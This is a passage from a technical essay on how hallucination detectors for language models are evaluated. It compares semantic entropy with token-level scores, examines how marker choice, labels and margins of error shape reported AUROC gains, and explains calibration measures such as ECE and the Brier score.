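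The scores can also depend on the models that judge meaning. In the BSkyB example, the model's main answer and the reference differed in the same way as the sampled answers, with one giving the full date and the other only the year. A marking model as strict as the clustering model would label the answer wrong, so the high entropy would count as a successful detection. A more lenient marker would label it right, and the same entropy would count against the method. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model for both jobs because its errors could inflate the method's AUROC, although they expect the effect to be small when the judge rarely errs. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for clustering and GPT-4 for marking, but models from the same company may judge meaning in similar ways. The team also checked GPT-4's labels against human ratings, which limits how large this effect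 could be.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also give a formula for systematic errors, but it can miss this effect. It assumes that when the marker mislabels one of two correct answers, the score is equally likely to rank either first. In the length example, the mislabelled answer is always the longer one, so length always ranks it as less certain. The formula predicts a measured AUROC of 0.67 for length, but the actual figure is 0.83.

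### Picking a favourable marker

Ielanskyi and colleagues also asked how much a researcher could gain by choosing the labelling function after seeing the results. They counted how often each uncertainty method ranked in the top three on question-answering sets, once using the average result over many judging models and once using whichever labelling function suited the method best. Six of the 14 methods they compared are listed here.

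| Method | Top-three share, average of judges | Top-three share, most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy with length normalisation | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| Log-probability of the likeliest answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| P(True) | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Semantic entropy without length normalisation | 0.125 | 0.333 |

If all 14 methods were equally good, each would reach the top three about 21% of the time. Semantic entropy without length normalisation and perplexity, a token-level score based on the average log-probability of the tokens in one answer, get there less often than that under the averaged judges and much more often under favourable labels. The increase is strikingly large, although some increase was almost certain because the researcher in this exercise always picks the best result available.

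Answer length does better here than in Santilli and colleagues' study, where it ranked last when models judged correctness. The prompts may explain some of the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves little room for length to vary with the model's uncertainty.

Ielanskyi and colleagues report conflicting results on length normalisation. In their discussion, they call it harmful in practically every setting except a test that scrambles the input text. But in their table, normalised semantic entropy has the highest top-three share of any method under the averaged judges, more than four times the share of the unnormalised version. Part of the conflict may arise because the discussion covers several kinds of task while the table covers only question answering, and because a share of top-three places is not an average AUROC. Still, the question-answering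 results don't support the claim that normalisation harms semantic entropy there. The claim fits the token-level scores better, since the unnormalised log-probability of the most likely answer did better than perplexity.

Farquhar and colleagues normalised by length, so the first row of the table is the relevant one for the *Nature* results. In that row, the method does well and gains only 0.10 from favourable labels. The rise from 0.125 to 0.333 is for a variant that they did not use as their main method.

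### Better labels

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several judging models. They collected 14 sets of labels for the same answers, varying the model, the prompt and the random draw, and calculated an AUROC from each. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC was as high as 0.04, so repeating an experiment with a different judge could easily change a result by 0.05. Averaging over four judges cut the standard deviation roughly in half, and using more than ten added little. Running the judges for the whole project cost about 40 dollars.

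This does not mean that the 0.10 gap in the *Nature* study is noise. The gap is an average over 30 combinations of model and dataset, and both methods were scored against the same labels, so some of the marking errors cancel in the difference. However, GPT-4 marked all 30 combinations, so any systematic bias in its marking would not average out.

The recommended procedure calculates an AUROC for each judge and then takes the mean. This reduces the noise but not the bias towards 0.5, because each judge's AUROC is already too low. Taking a majority vote of the judges' labels first would reduce the bias. If three judges each make independent errors 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. On a balanced set, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.79 would then score 0.774 by majority vote and 0.732 by averaging. Real judges' errors are unlikely to be independent, though, since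 a faulty reference answer can mislead all of them.

Tasks with exact checks need no judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems, checked by unit tests, and writing tasks with strict constraints that a program can verify. Simple methods did comparatively well outside question answering, and no method was best everywhere. For code, Ielanskyi and colleagues single out the log-probability of the likeliest answer and EigenScore, which measures how widely the model's internal representations of several answers are spread. Semantic entropy has an obvious disadvantage on constrained writing because, as with a request for a city in France, many answers with different meanings are correct.

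Amit and colleagues built a benchmark on exact checks. Its tasks include matrix multiplication and translating DNA, and a program generates each problem together with its only correct answer. They tested more than 50 models but no methods that sample several answers, so the benchmark does not yet have a result for semantic entropy. Exact checks also depend on the choice of scoring rule. Theirs compares the output with the correct answer position by position, so a model that leaves out one item early is marked wrong on later items too. When they aligned the two sequences before comparing them, measured accuracy rose on every task.

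To combine results from different tasks, Ielanskyi and colleagues use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each combination of model and dataset is a game between two uncertainty methods, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. All methods start at 1,000 points, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of winning a game. The ratings summarise many contradictory tables in one number per method, but they ignore the size of each win, so winning by 0.001 counts as much as winning by 0.1.

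### Right, or marked right?

A credence in "Paris is the capital of France" is about France, but a correctness label records whether a marker thinks that two texts match. This was true even of the human labels in Santilli and colleagues' study, because the instructions told people to ignore their own knowledge and judge only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. A model could be rightly confident that the actor in *The Eagle Has Landed* was Donald Sutherland and still be marked wrong by a judge that took the list of accepted answers literally.

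If the labeling errors are random, they affect claims about the order of a model's confidence less than claims about its degree. Suppose a model has perfectly calibrated credences and the marker mislabels 10% of the answers at random. The marker will label a share of $0.9c + 0.1(1-c)$ of the answers held at credence $c$ as right. Answers held at 0.95 will look right only 86% of the time, so the model will seem overconfident when it isn't. A researcher can usually ignore this when comparing two methods by AUROC, but needs an estimate of the marker's error rate to judge whether 0.95 is the right number.

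In one test that needs no correctness labels, Ielanskyi and colleagues shuffled some of the words in the passages that accompany CoQA and SQuAD questions and checked whether the uncertainty scores rose as the shuffling got worse. This is a crude test of whether a score responds to evidence, as a credence should, because shuffling damages the evidence and leaves the question unchanged. Length normalisation helped semantic entropy on this test. The length of the model's answer was also a very strong predictor, although it is not a degree of belief.

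Marking errors that correlate with the score are harder to allow for, because they depend on the score as well as the marker. A score can get a higher AUROC by tracking whether answers are true, or by tracking whatever makes the marker reject true answers. The AUROC alone cannot distinguish the two, but people can by checking a sample of the answers that the marker rejected and that also scored as likely to be wrong.

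## How large is the gain over token-level scores?

In the 2024 experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790 and naive entropy had 0.691. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, semantic entropy ranks the correct answer as more certain about 79 times in 100, and naive entropy does so about 69 times. Semantic entropy therefore puts about 21 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, about a third fewer than naive entropy's 31.

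The number of extra errors a system would catch depends on its threshold for refusing to answer, so a gain of 0.10 in AUROC doesn't mean it would catch ten more in every hundred. If the threshold were set at the uncertainty score of a randomly chosen correct answer, the system would on average withhold 79% of its wrong answers with semantic entropy and 69% with naive entropy. But it would also withhold about half of its correct answers, which few users would accept.

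The next table holds constant the share of correct answers that the system refuses. It assumes that the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of the same width, which is only a rough model of entropy scores.

| Correct answers refused | Wrong answers refused at AUROC 0.691 | Wrong answers refused at AUROC 0.790 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 28% | 44% |
| 50% | 76% | 87% |
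| 90% | 98% | 99% |

The better score catches 16 more of every 100 errors if the system can refuse 10% of the correct answers, but only about seven more if it can refuse 1%. *From Tokens to Semantics* reports how many errors each score catches at fixed limits on false alarms, from 1% to 15% of the correct answers, because human reviewers can check only a limited number. The best score can depend on the limit. On AmbigQA, a token-level score did best at limits of 1% to 3%, and CoCoA did best at higher limits. CoCoA multiplies an answer's token-level uncertainty by its average difference in meaning from the other samples.

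### The margin of error

An AUROC from 200 correct and 200 wrong answers is an average over 40,000 pairs. If the pairs were independent, its standard error would be about 0.002. But each answer appears in 200 pairs, so one unusual answer affects many of them. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula that allows for this:

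$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_w - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_c - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_c\, n_w}}$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC, and $n_c$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. $Q_1$ is the probability that two random wrong answers both get a higher uncertainty score than one random correct answer. $Q_2$ is the probability that one random wrong answer gets a higher score than both of two random correct answers. Hanley and McNeil found that $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ are good approximations for many kinds of score.

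For an AUROC of 0.79 and 200 answers of each kind, $Q_1$ is 0.653, $Q_2$ is 0.697 and the standard error is 0.023, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.75 to 0.83. For naive entropy's AUROC of 0.691, the standard error is 0.026.

If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be $\sqrt{0.023^2 + 0.026^2}$, or 0.035. In practice, researchers calculate both scores for the same answers, which makes the comparison more precise. If a test set happens to contain many wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample, both AUROCs fall, and most of the effect cancels in the difference. With a correlation $r$ between the two AUROCs, the standard error of the difference is

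$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

which is 0.025 if $r$ is 0.5. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), has a table for estimating $r$ that assumes bell-shaped distributions. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, provided a test that makes no such assumption.

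Because the scores are paired, overlapping intervals are also weak evidence of a tie. AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.82 on the same 400 answers have overlapping 95% intervals, but if $r = 0.5$, they differ by more than 2.5 standard errors of the difference.

Detecting a small AUROC gap takes far more data than detecting a large one. Hanley and McNeil calculated how many cases a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap when each score is tested on separate cases. A gap between 0.70 and 0.80 takes 158 positive and 158 negative cases per score, and a gap between 0.80 and 0.90 takes 110 of each. By the same formula, a gap between 0.70 and 0.72 takes about 4,100 of each. Testing both scores on the same questions reduces these numbers, but a gain of 0.02 on a few hundred questions is still hard to tell from chance.

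### Differences in wording

Naive entropy can be split into two parts. The first is semantic entropy, and the second is the average entropy of the wording within each cluster:

$$H(\text{strings}) = SE + \sum_c P(c)\, H(\text{strings within } c)$$

Grouping answers by meaning removes the entropy that comes from differences in wording. If that entropy were the same for every question, removing it would lower every score by the same amount and leave AUROC unchanged. Grouping therefore helps only because some questions allow more variety of wording than others.

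Suppose a model answers one question correctly, with cluster probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and each answer has eight equally likely wordings. Its semantic entropy is 0.33, and the wording adds $\ln 8$, or 2.08, for a naive entropy of about 2.4. On another question the model is wrong, with two clusters at 0.5 each and only two equally likely wordings per answer. Its semantic entropy is 0.69 and its naive entropy is about 1.4. The model therefore seems more certain of its wrong answer when measured by naive entropy, but more certain of its correct answer when measured by semantic entropy.

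This suggests that the gain should be larger for long answers, which can be reworded in more ways. The published results fit that pattern. The 2023 study by Kuhn and colleagues used short answers, and semantic entropy beat length-normalised entropy over strings by 0.03 on TriviaQA and 0.02 on CoQA. The 2024 study used full-sentence answers and found a gain of 0.10. The two studies also differed in their models, labels and entropy formulas, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

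### Perplexity and answer length

Naive entropy and semantic entropy use the same ten samples, so the number of samples cannot explain the gap between them. It could matter for token-level scores that use only one answer, such as perplexity. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares all three scores. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B between 3,610 and 4,150 questions from each of NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, without the accompanying passages, and asked the models to answer "as briefly as possible". As in the *Nature* study, they drew ten samples and marked a separate low-temperature answer. They ran the experiment once with no examples in the prompt and once with five (a few-shot prompt).

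These are the mean AUROCs over the three datasets, with GPT-4o mini as the judge of correctness.

| Score | Answers used | Llama, no examples | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.725 | 0.784 | 0.570 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy over strings | 10 | 0.617 | 0.759 | 0.633 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
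| Average answer length | 10 | 0.680 | 0.721 | 0.645 | 0.713 |

Using ten answers instead of one did not reliably help. Without grouping, the ten-answer score was worse than perplexity on Llama and better on Mistral. Grouping by meaning raised AUROC in all four columns, by 0.014 to 0.143. The smallest gain was on Llama with a few-shot prompt, perhaps because the examples taught it a standard answer format, which left less variation in wording for grouping to remove.

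Semantic entropy scored 0.097 higher than perplexity on Mistral with the few-shot prompt, almost the same as the headline gain reported in 2024. On Llama, perplexity scored 0.011 higher. That difference is too small to mean much, since the paper's tables give two values for Mistral's few-shot perplexity, 0.635 and 0.645.

The researchers also labelled every answer by word overlap, using a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3. This changed the result for Mistral on NQ-Open without examples:

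| Labels | Answers labelled correct | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 7.8% | 0.852 | 0.836 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.0% | 0.584 | 0.729 |

Both rows use the same answers and uncertainty scores, but perplexity leads by 0.016 with one set of labels and trails by 0.145 with the other. The word-overlap rule rejected most of the answers that GPT-4o mini accepted, often because they were long.

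*The Illusion of Progress* says in its abstract that the performance of some detectors drops by "up to 45.9%". The largest drop in this table is perplexity's, from 0.852 to 0.584. That difference of 0.268 is 45.9% of the lower number but 31% of the higher one. A percentage drop normally means a share of the starting value, so 31% is the better figure.

Three people also marked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. By their marks, 40.1% of the answers scored as wrong using word overlap were wrong, compared with 73.6% of those scored as wrong using GPT-4o mini. One passage of the paper describes the precision of word overlap as high, but the table of results and the abstract both show that it was low. The researchers deliberately chose many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so word overlap is probably more precise on ordinary answers than on this sample.

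The result for answer length is harder to dismiss as a labelling problem, because it holds with GPT-4o mini's labels. The average length of ten answers, which uses neither their probabilities nor their meanings, had AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.71 with few-shot prompts. On Mistral, that is only 0.019 below semantic entropy. Semantic entropy also correlated with answer length (0.44 on Llama and 0.63 on Mistral), so some of its success may come from wrong answers tending to be longer.

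Refusals may account for part of this. The researchers counted them as hallucinations, and refusals such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" are longer than most answers to trivia questions. Llama with a few-shot prompt refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, so refusals made up more than a quarter of its supposed errors. They also hurt semantic entropy's performance, because a model that refuses in all ten samples gets a score of zero.

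The paper is fairly favourable to semantic entropy, despite its title. With GPT-4o mini's labels, semantic entropy had the highest mean AUROC of the methods tested in three of the four columns, and its AUROC changed less than that of most other methods when the labels changed.

### The probability of the likeliest answer

Perplexity is a weak representative of token-level scores because it averages over the tokens of an answer. Suppose a model gives a one-token name a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99. The geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the inverse of perplexity, is 0.54 for a two-token answer and 0.88 for a ten-token sentence, although the model is just as unsure of the name. The probabilities of the whole strings are much closer, at 0.30 and 0.27.

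*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) proposes measuring uncertainty with the whole-string probability of the model's most likely output. The measure comes from the theory of scoring rules, which are formulas for grading probability forecasts. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's expected penalty is the entropy of the forecast. Under the zero-one rule, which depends only on whether the forecaster's favourite outcome occurred, the expected penalty is one minus the probability of that outcome. If a model's most likely answer is "David Fincher", with a probability of 0.76, its uncertainty by this measure is 0.24.

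Finding the most likely output exactly would mean searching all possible strings, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. This method needs one answer instead of ten and no entailment checks. Applying the same argument to meanings leads to the top-cluster probability, but they leave a detailed study of that score to later work.

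They tested six models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B, each before and after instruction training. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SVAMP. They marked short-phrase answers in two ways, by word overlap and with a judging model, and full-sentence answers only with the judging model. That makes 18 combinations of model, answer type and marking method.

| Score | Answers used | Mean AUROC |
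|---|---|---|
| Whole-string probability of the greedy answer | 1 | 0.721 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | 0.707 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 10 | 0.703 |
| Semantic entropy, not length-normalised | 10 | 0.690 |
| Entropy over strings, length-normalised | 10 | 0.689 |
| Entropy over strings, not length-normalised | 10 | 0.677 |

Each mean has a standard error of 0.003. The single-answer score was the best in 13 of the 18 combinations. Its lead over discrete semantic entropy was about 0.02 with word-overlap labels and about 0.01 with labels from the judging model. It was not the best in any of the three combinations for the instruction-trained 70-billion-parameter model, which is the closest of the six models to a commercial chatbot. On full-sentence answers, it was the best for three of the six models.

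The table also shows a much smaller gain from grouping by meaning than the 0.10 in the *Nature* study. With length normalisation, which Farquhar and colleagues used, grouping raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.703. It added about 0.01 for short phrases and 0.03 for full sentences. The larger gain for full sentences fits the argument about wording. However, all the AUROCs for full sentences were low, between 0.53 and 0.65, and labelling errors may have reduced the differences between methods.

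The performance of token probabilities also depends on which answer is scored. On TriviaQA, the probability of a randomly sampled answer was a much worse score than the probability of the greedy one. Beam search, which keeps several candidate strings while looking for the most likely, was only slightly better than greedy decoding. Scoring an arbitrary sample, or normalising by length, may therefore make token probabilities look less useful than they are. For example, Phillips and colleagues found a gap of 0.18 in favour of semantic entropy on TriviaQA, but their token-level score was an average over the tokens.

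### The model that does the grouping

Semantic entropy benefits from a second model, which naive entropy does not use. In the *Nature* study, GPT-3.5 grouped the answers by meaning, while the models under test had as few as 7 billion parameters. If a small model answers "Mark Twain" five times and "Samuel Clemens" five times, the answers form one cluster only if GPT-3.5 treats the two names as equivalent. The low entropy then partly reflects GPT-3.5's knowledge.

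A comparison that changes only the grouping step can show how much the judge matters. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual entailment-based grouping with a method that merges identical strings, then answers with very similar embeddings, and only then checks entailment, before reconsidering borderline cases. They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on 500 questions per dataset.

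| Dataset | Model | Usual grouping | New grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with passages | Llama 3 8B | 0.614 | 0.730 |
| SQuAD with passages | Qwen3 14B | 0.533 | 0.706 |
| SQuAD without passages | Llama 3 8B | 0.766 | 0.800 |
| SQuAD without passages | Qwen3 14B | 0.669 | 0.701 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.828 | 0.870 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 14B | 0.817 | 0.833 |

In the first two rows, better grouping raises AUROC by more than the gain over naive entropy in the *Nature* study. Those rows are the noisiest, because the models made few mistakes when they had the passages. The other four gains range from 0.016 to 0.042. This dependence on grouping is awkward for reading cluster probabilities as the model's credences, since changing the judge changes the probabilities while the model stays the same.

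The token-level baselines in the same experiments may be misleading. Tong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.172 for token-level entropy on TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B. A score that far below 0.5 is informative, because reversing it gives an AUROC of 0.828, the same as ordinary semantic entropy. Reversed token entropy would match or beat ordinary semantic entropy in five of the six rows above and trail by 0.001 in the other. The simplest explanation is that the score was entered with the wrong sign, but Tong and colleagues do not comment on it.

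Semantic entropy seems to gain little from token probabilities, since counting samples already estimates the cluster probabilities. The discrete version, which omits token probabilities, did about as well in the *Nature* study and slightly better in Aichberger and colleagues' averages.

The gain over naive entropy therefore comes from counting meanings instead of strings, not from a better source of probabilities. But good results from the discrete version don't show that token probabilities are uninformative. The single-answer score uses only token probabilities, and it had the highest average in Aichberger and colleagues' tests.

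### Results on GPT-5.4

The most recent model in these comparisons is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which *From Tokens to Semantics* tested in September 2026. Over seven datasets, discrete semantic entropy had AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.62, with an average of 0.55. TopK, a token-level score, had AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81, with an average of 0.69, and scored higher on every dataset. The average gap is larger than the one in the *Nature* study, which favored semantic entropy.

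TopK normally adds the average entropy over the few most likely tokens at each step to the variance of the answers' average log-probabilities across the ten samples. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's interface returned only one candidate token per step, which makes the entropy term zero. The score that beat semantic entropy was therefore just the variance, which is affected by differences in wording as well as meaning.

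The grouping method probably explains some of the gap, because it grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings and did not check entailment. One question in the finance dataset has the answer "December 15, 2022", and a model gave the right day and month but the year 2021. These dates have similar embeddings, so they may end up in one cluster even though neither entails the other.

The researchers also calculated an entropy from the similarities between the answers, without sorting the answers into clusters. This raised the AUROC from 0.492 to 0.750 on the financial summaries and from 0.500 to 0.774 on handwritten cheques. GPT-5.4's answers varied in ways related to its mistakes, but clustering hid the variation.

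The samples had at most 200 questions per dataset, and one had only 30. Across all 26 usable combinations of four models and seven datasets, scores based on meaning alone led only once. Classifiers trained on both token probabilities and meanings led or tied for the lead in 11, but they need labelled examples. Phillips and colleagues, whose 2026 study did check entailment, found semantic entropy ahead of their token-level score on all three of their datasets. Their models were smaller and their token-level score was weaker, so the two studies do not settle how semantic entropy with entailment-based grouping would compare with the probability of the greedy answer on GPT-5.4.

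### How to read a claimed gain

1. Identify the token-level score. It may use one answer or ten, a greedy answer or a random sample, and a whole-string probability or an average over tokens. If the whole-string probability of the greedy answer is missing, the paper may have beaten a weak rival.
2. Look for an AUROC well below 0.5 among the baselines, and subtract it from 1 before comparing. See whether answer length is among the baselines too.
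3. Find out who labelled the answers. A gain that appears only with word-overlap labels may come from the labels.
4. Estimate the margin of error. Near an AUROC of 0.8, the standard error is about $0.32/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ answers of each kind, and the standard error of a paired difference is about the same if the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5. With 200 answers of each kind, a gap on one dataset should be at least 0.045.
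5. Check whether the model that grouped the answers is stronger than the model that wrote them, and whether the gain survives a change of grouping model.
6. Choose the share of correct answers that the system can afford to refuse, and compare how many errors each score catches at that point.

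## Can a score rank answers well and still be a poor probability?

A score can rank answers perfectly and still be a very poor estimate of how likely each one is to be right. Exactly correct probabilities can also have an AUROC only a little above chance. Rescaling a score never changes its AUROC, so calibration has to be measured separately.

### Measuring calibration

The simplest tool for checking calibration is a reliability diagram. A researcher groups answers by confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and plots each group's accuracy against its average confidence. For a well-calibrated score, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, because the answers are right less often than their confidence implies, and points above it show underconfidence.

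Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\, |a_j - f_j|$$

Here $N_j$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $j$, $a_j$ is their accuracy and $f_j$ their average confidence. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this formula for calibration and AUROC for discrimination, as separate criteria. Errors within a group can cancel in the ECE. If half of a group has confidence 0.62 and is right 90% of the time, and the other half has confidence 0.68 and is right 40% of the time, the group's accuracy and average confidence are both 0.65, so it adds nothing to the ECE.

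The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, doesn't need groups. It also splits into three parts when there are only a few distinct confidence values. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a paper on human confidence judgements, set out the split:

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}(f_j - a_j)^2 - \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}(a_j - a)^2$$

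The term $a(1-a)$ depends only on the overall accuracy $a$. The middle sum measures calibration and is 0 when every stated probability matches the frequency of correct answers. The last sum, called resolution, is larger when the groups differ more in accuracy. Higher resolution lowers the Brier score, and lower scores are better.

### Failure in both directions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a credence of 0.6 in 50 of its answers and 0.8 in the other 50. Both credences are perfectly calibrated, so 30 of the answers at 0.6 and 40 of those at 0.8 are correct. Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher credence in 40 × 20 = 800 pairs, and the two tie in 1,000. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (800 + 500)/2,100, or about 0.62.

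Replacing 0.6 with 0.01 and 0.8 with 0.02 leaves every comparison unchanged, but the model now seems to disbelieve answers that are mostly right. The last row of the table shows a model with a credence of 0.7 in every answer.

| Credences | AUROC | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.685 | 0.478 | 0.01 | 0.678 |
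| 0.7 throughout | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

If 70% of answers are correct, giving every answer a score of 0.7 produces a perfect ECE but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues make the same point in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) about a system that guesses between two options and always reports 50%.

For perfectly calibrated credences, AUROC measures how spread out they are. Suppose two questions have credences $p$ and $p'$, with $p$ the larger. The chance that only the answer held at $p$ is right is $p(1-p')$, and the chance that only the other is right is $p'(1-p)$. The difference between these chances is $p - p'$. Averaging over all pairs of questions gives

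$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{D}{4a(1-a)}$$

where $D$ is the average absolute difference between the credences of two randomly chosen questions. In the example $D$ is 0.1 and $a$ is 0.7, which gives 0.62 again. A low AUROC is therefore no evidence of bad credences. The questions may simply be about equally hard.

Fleming and Lau describe a person with the opposite problem. She rates every answer she gets right as 90% likely to be correct and every answer she gets wrong as 80% likely, and she is right 60% of the time. Her AUROC is 1, but her Brier score is 0.262, which is worse than the 0.24 she would get by saying 60% every time. Anyone who knew her habits could pick out all her mistakes, but someone who took her 80% literally would trust answers that are always wrong. By Fleming and Lau's formula, her resolution is already at its maximum of 0.24 because her ratings separate right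 from wrong completely, although they write that more varied ratings could raise it further.

### Answer frequencies as probabilities

Cluster probabilities are already on a scale from 0 to 1, so researchers can test their calibration directly, although Kuhn and colleagues thought a Brier score for meanings was intractable. Tian and colleagues tested calibration this way in 2023. They drew ten samples per question, used a language model to group them by meaning, and returned the most common answer with its share of the samples as the confidence. They compared this top-cluster probability with the confidence the model stated in words. In the version of stated confidence below, the model lists four guesses with a probability for each, and its most likely guess counts as its answer.

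The accuracy area in the table is much the same as AURAC, so higher is better.

| Model and questions | ECE, answer frequency | ECE, stated confidence | Accuracy area, answer frequency | Accuracy area, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.869 | 0.896 |
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.203 | 0.418 | 0.455 |
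| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.959 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.619 |

On TriviaQA and SciQ, the two kinds of confidence are almost equally good for deciding which questions to refuse, but the answer frequencies have two to four times the calibration error. The frequencies do worst on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions that a model may repeat across samples. These calibration errors may not be comparable with the ECE figures in other papers, because Tian and colleagues describe theirs as an average "(squared)" error.

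Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on SimpleQA, which they introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They asked models the same question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. In every model they plotted, more frequent answers were more often right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, frequency roughly equalled accuracy. The smaller o1-mini and GPT-4o mini were less well calibrated than o1-preview and GPT-4o.

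Two features of this test have opposite effects on the gap between an answer's frequency and its accuracy. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. This removed questions that those models always get right and kept ones they always get wrong, so frequent answers are less accurate on SimpleQA than they would be on ordinary questions. Wei and colleagues also grouped answers by matching strings, so rewordings count as different answers and lower the frequency of the most common answer.

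Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran a much larger test, with more than 650 evaluations on TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. They tested calibration by comparing a model's semantic confidence, which is the probability of its most likely semantic class (the top-cluster probability), with its semantic accuracy, which is whether that class matches the reference answer. They estimated the confidence from 50 samples at temperature 1. Taking more samples reduces the upward bias in the largest cluster's share. For a model split evenly between two answers, that share would average 0.56 with 50 samples, compared with 0.62 with ten.

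Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated at every size when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models often weren't, and were typically overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. If a model gives some answers a probability of 70% and they are right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its prediction error by lowering that probability. Training on text should remove such easy gains, but reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily do so. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such gains remain, though other steps of their explanation are still conjecture. This matters for semantic entropy because all six main models in the *Nature* study were instruction-tuned.

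Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step before answering. On GSM8K they were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up far less than 100% of the samples.

### One set of samples, several probabilities

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, criticise earlier work on semantic uncertainty for testing discrimination and neglecting calibration. They compare seven ways of calculating cluster probabilities, and the choice can change which answer comes out as most probable. For example, a model might write "Paris", with probability 0.7, in seven of ten samples. In the other three it writes a four-token sentence that means Rome, with probability 0.3, which length normalisation raises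 to 0.74. Counting the samples gives Paris 0.70, and adding up the normalised probabilities gives it 0.69. Averaging them within each cluster, one of the new measures, gives Paris 0.49 and puts Rome ahead.

For all seven measures, Lamb and colleagues recommend fitting a single temperature on a calibration set of questions with reference answers. In their tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the fitted temperature improved calibration, discrimination and the performance of semantic entropy, compared with fixed values such as the 0.5 used in the 2023 study. Discrimination also improved when they graded the answer with the highest semantic confidence instead of a separate greedy answer.

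A temperature can change AUROC when confidence is the probability of the leading option among more than two, because it acts on each question's whole distribution, not on the final score. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which fitted a temperature on 1,000 four-option questions, says that the fit leaves AUROC unchanged because it preserves the order of the confidence values. For this measure of confidence, that is true with two options but not always with four. Suppose a model gives two of the four options 0.5 each on one question, and gives the four options 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 on another. A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales these probabilities, so the highest probability stays at 0.5 on the first question but rises from 0.4 to 0.57 on the second, which reverses their order.

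### The best-calibrated detector in HalluScan

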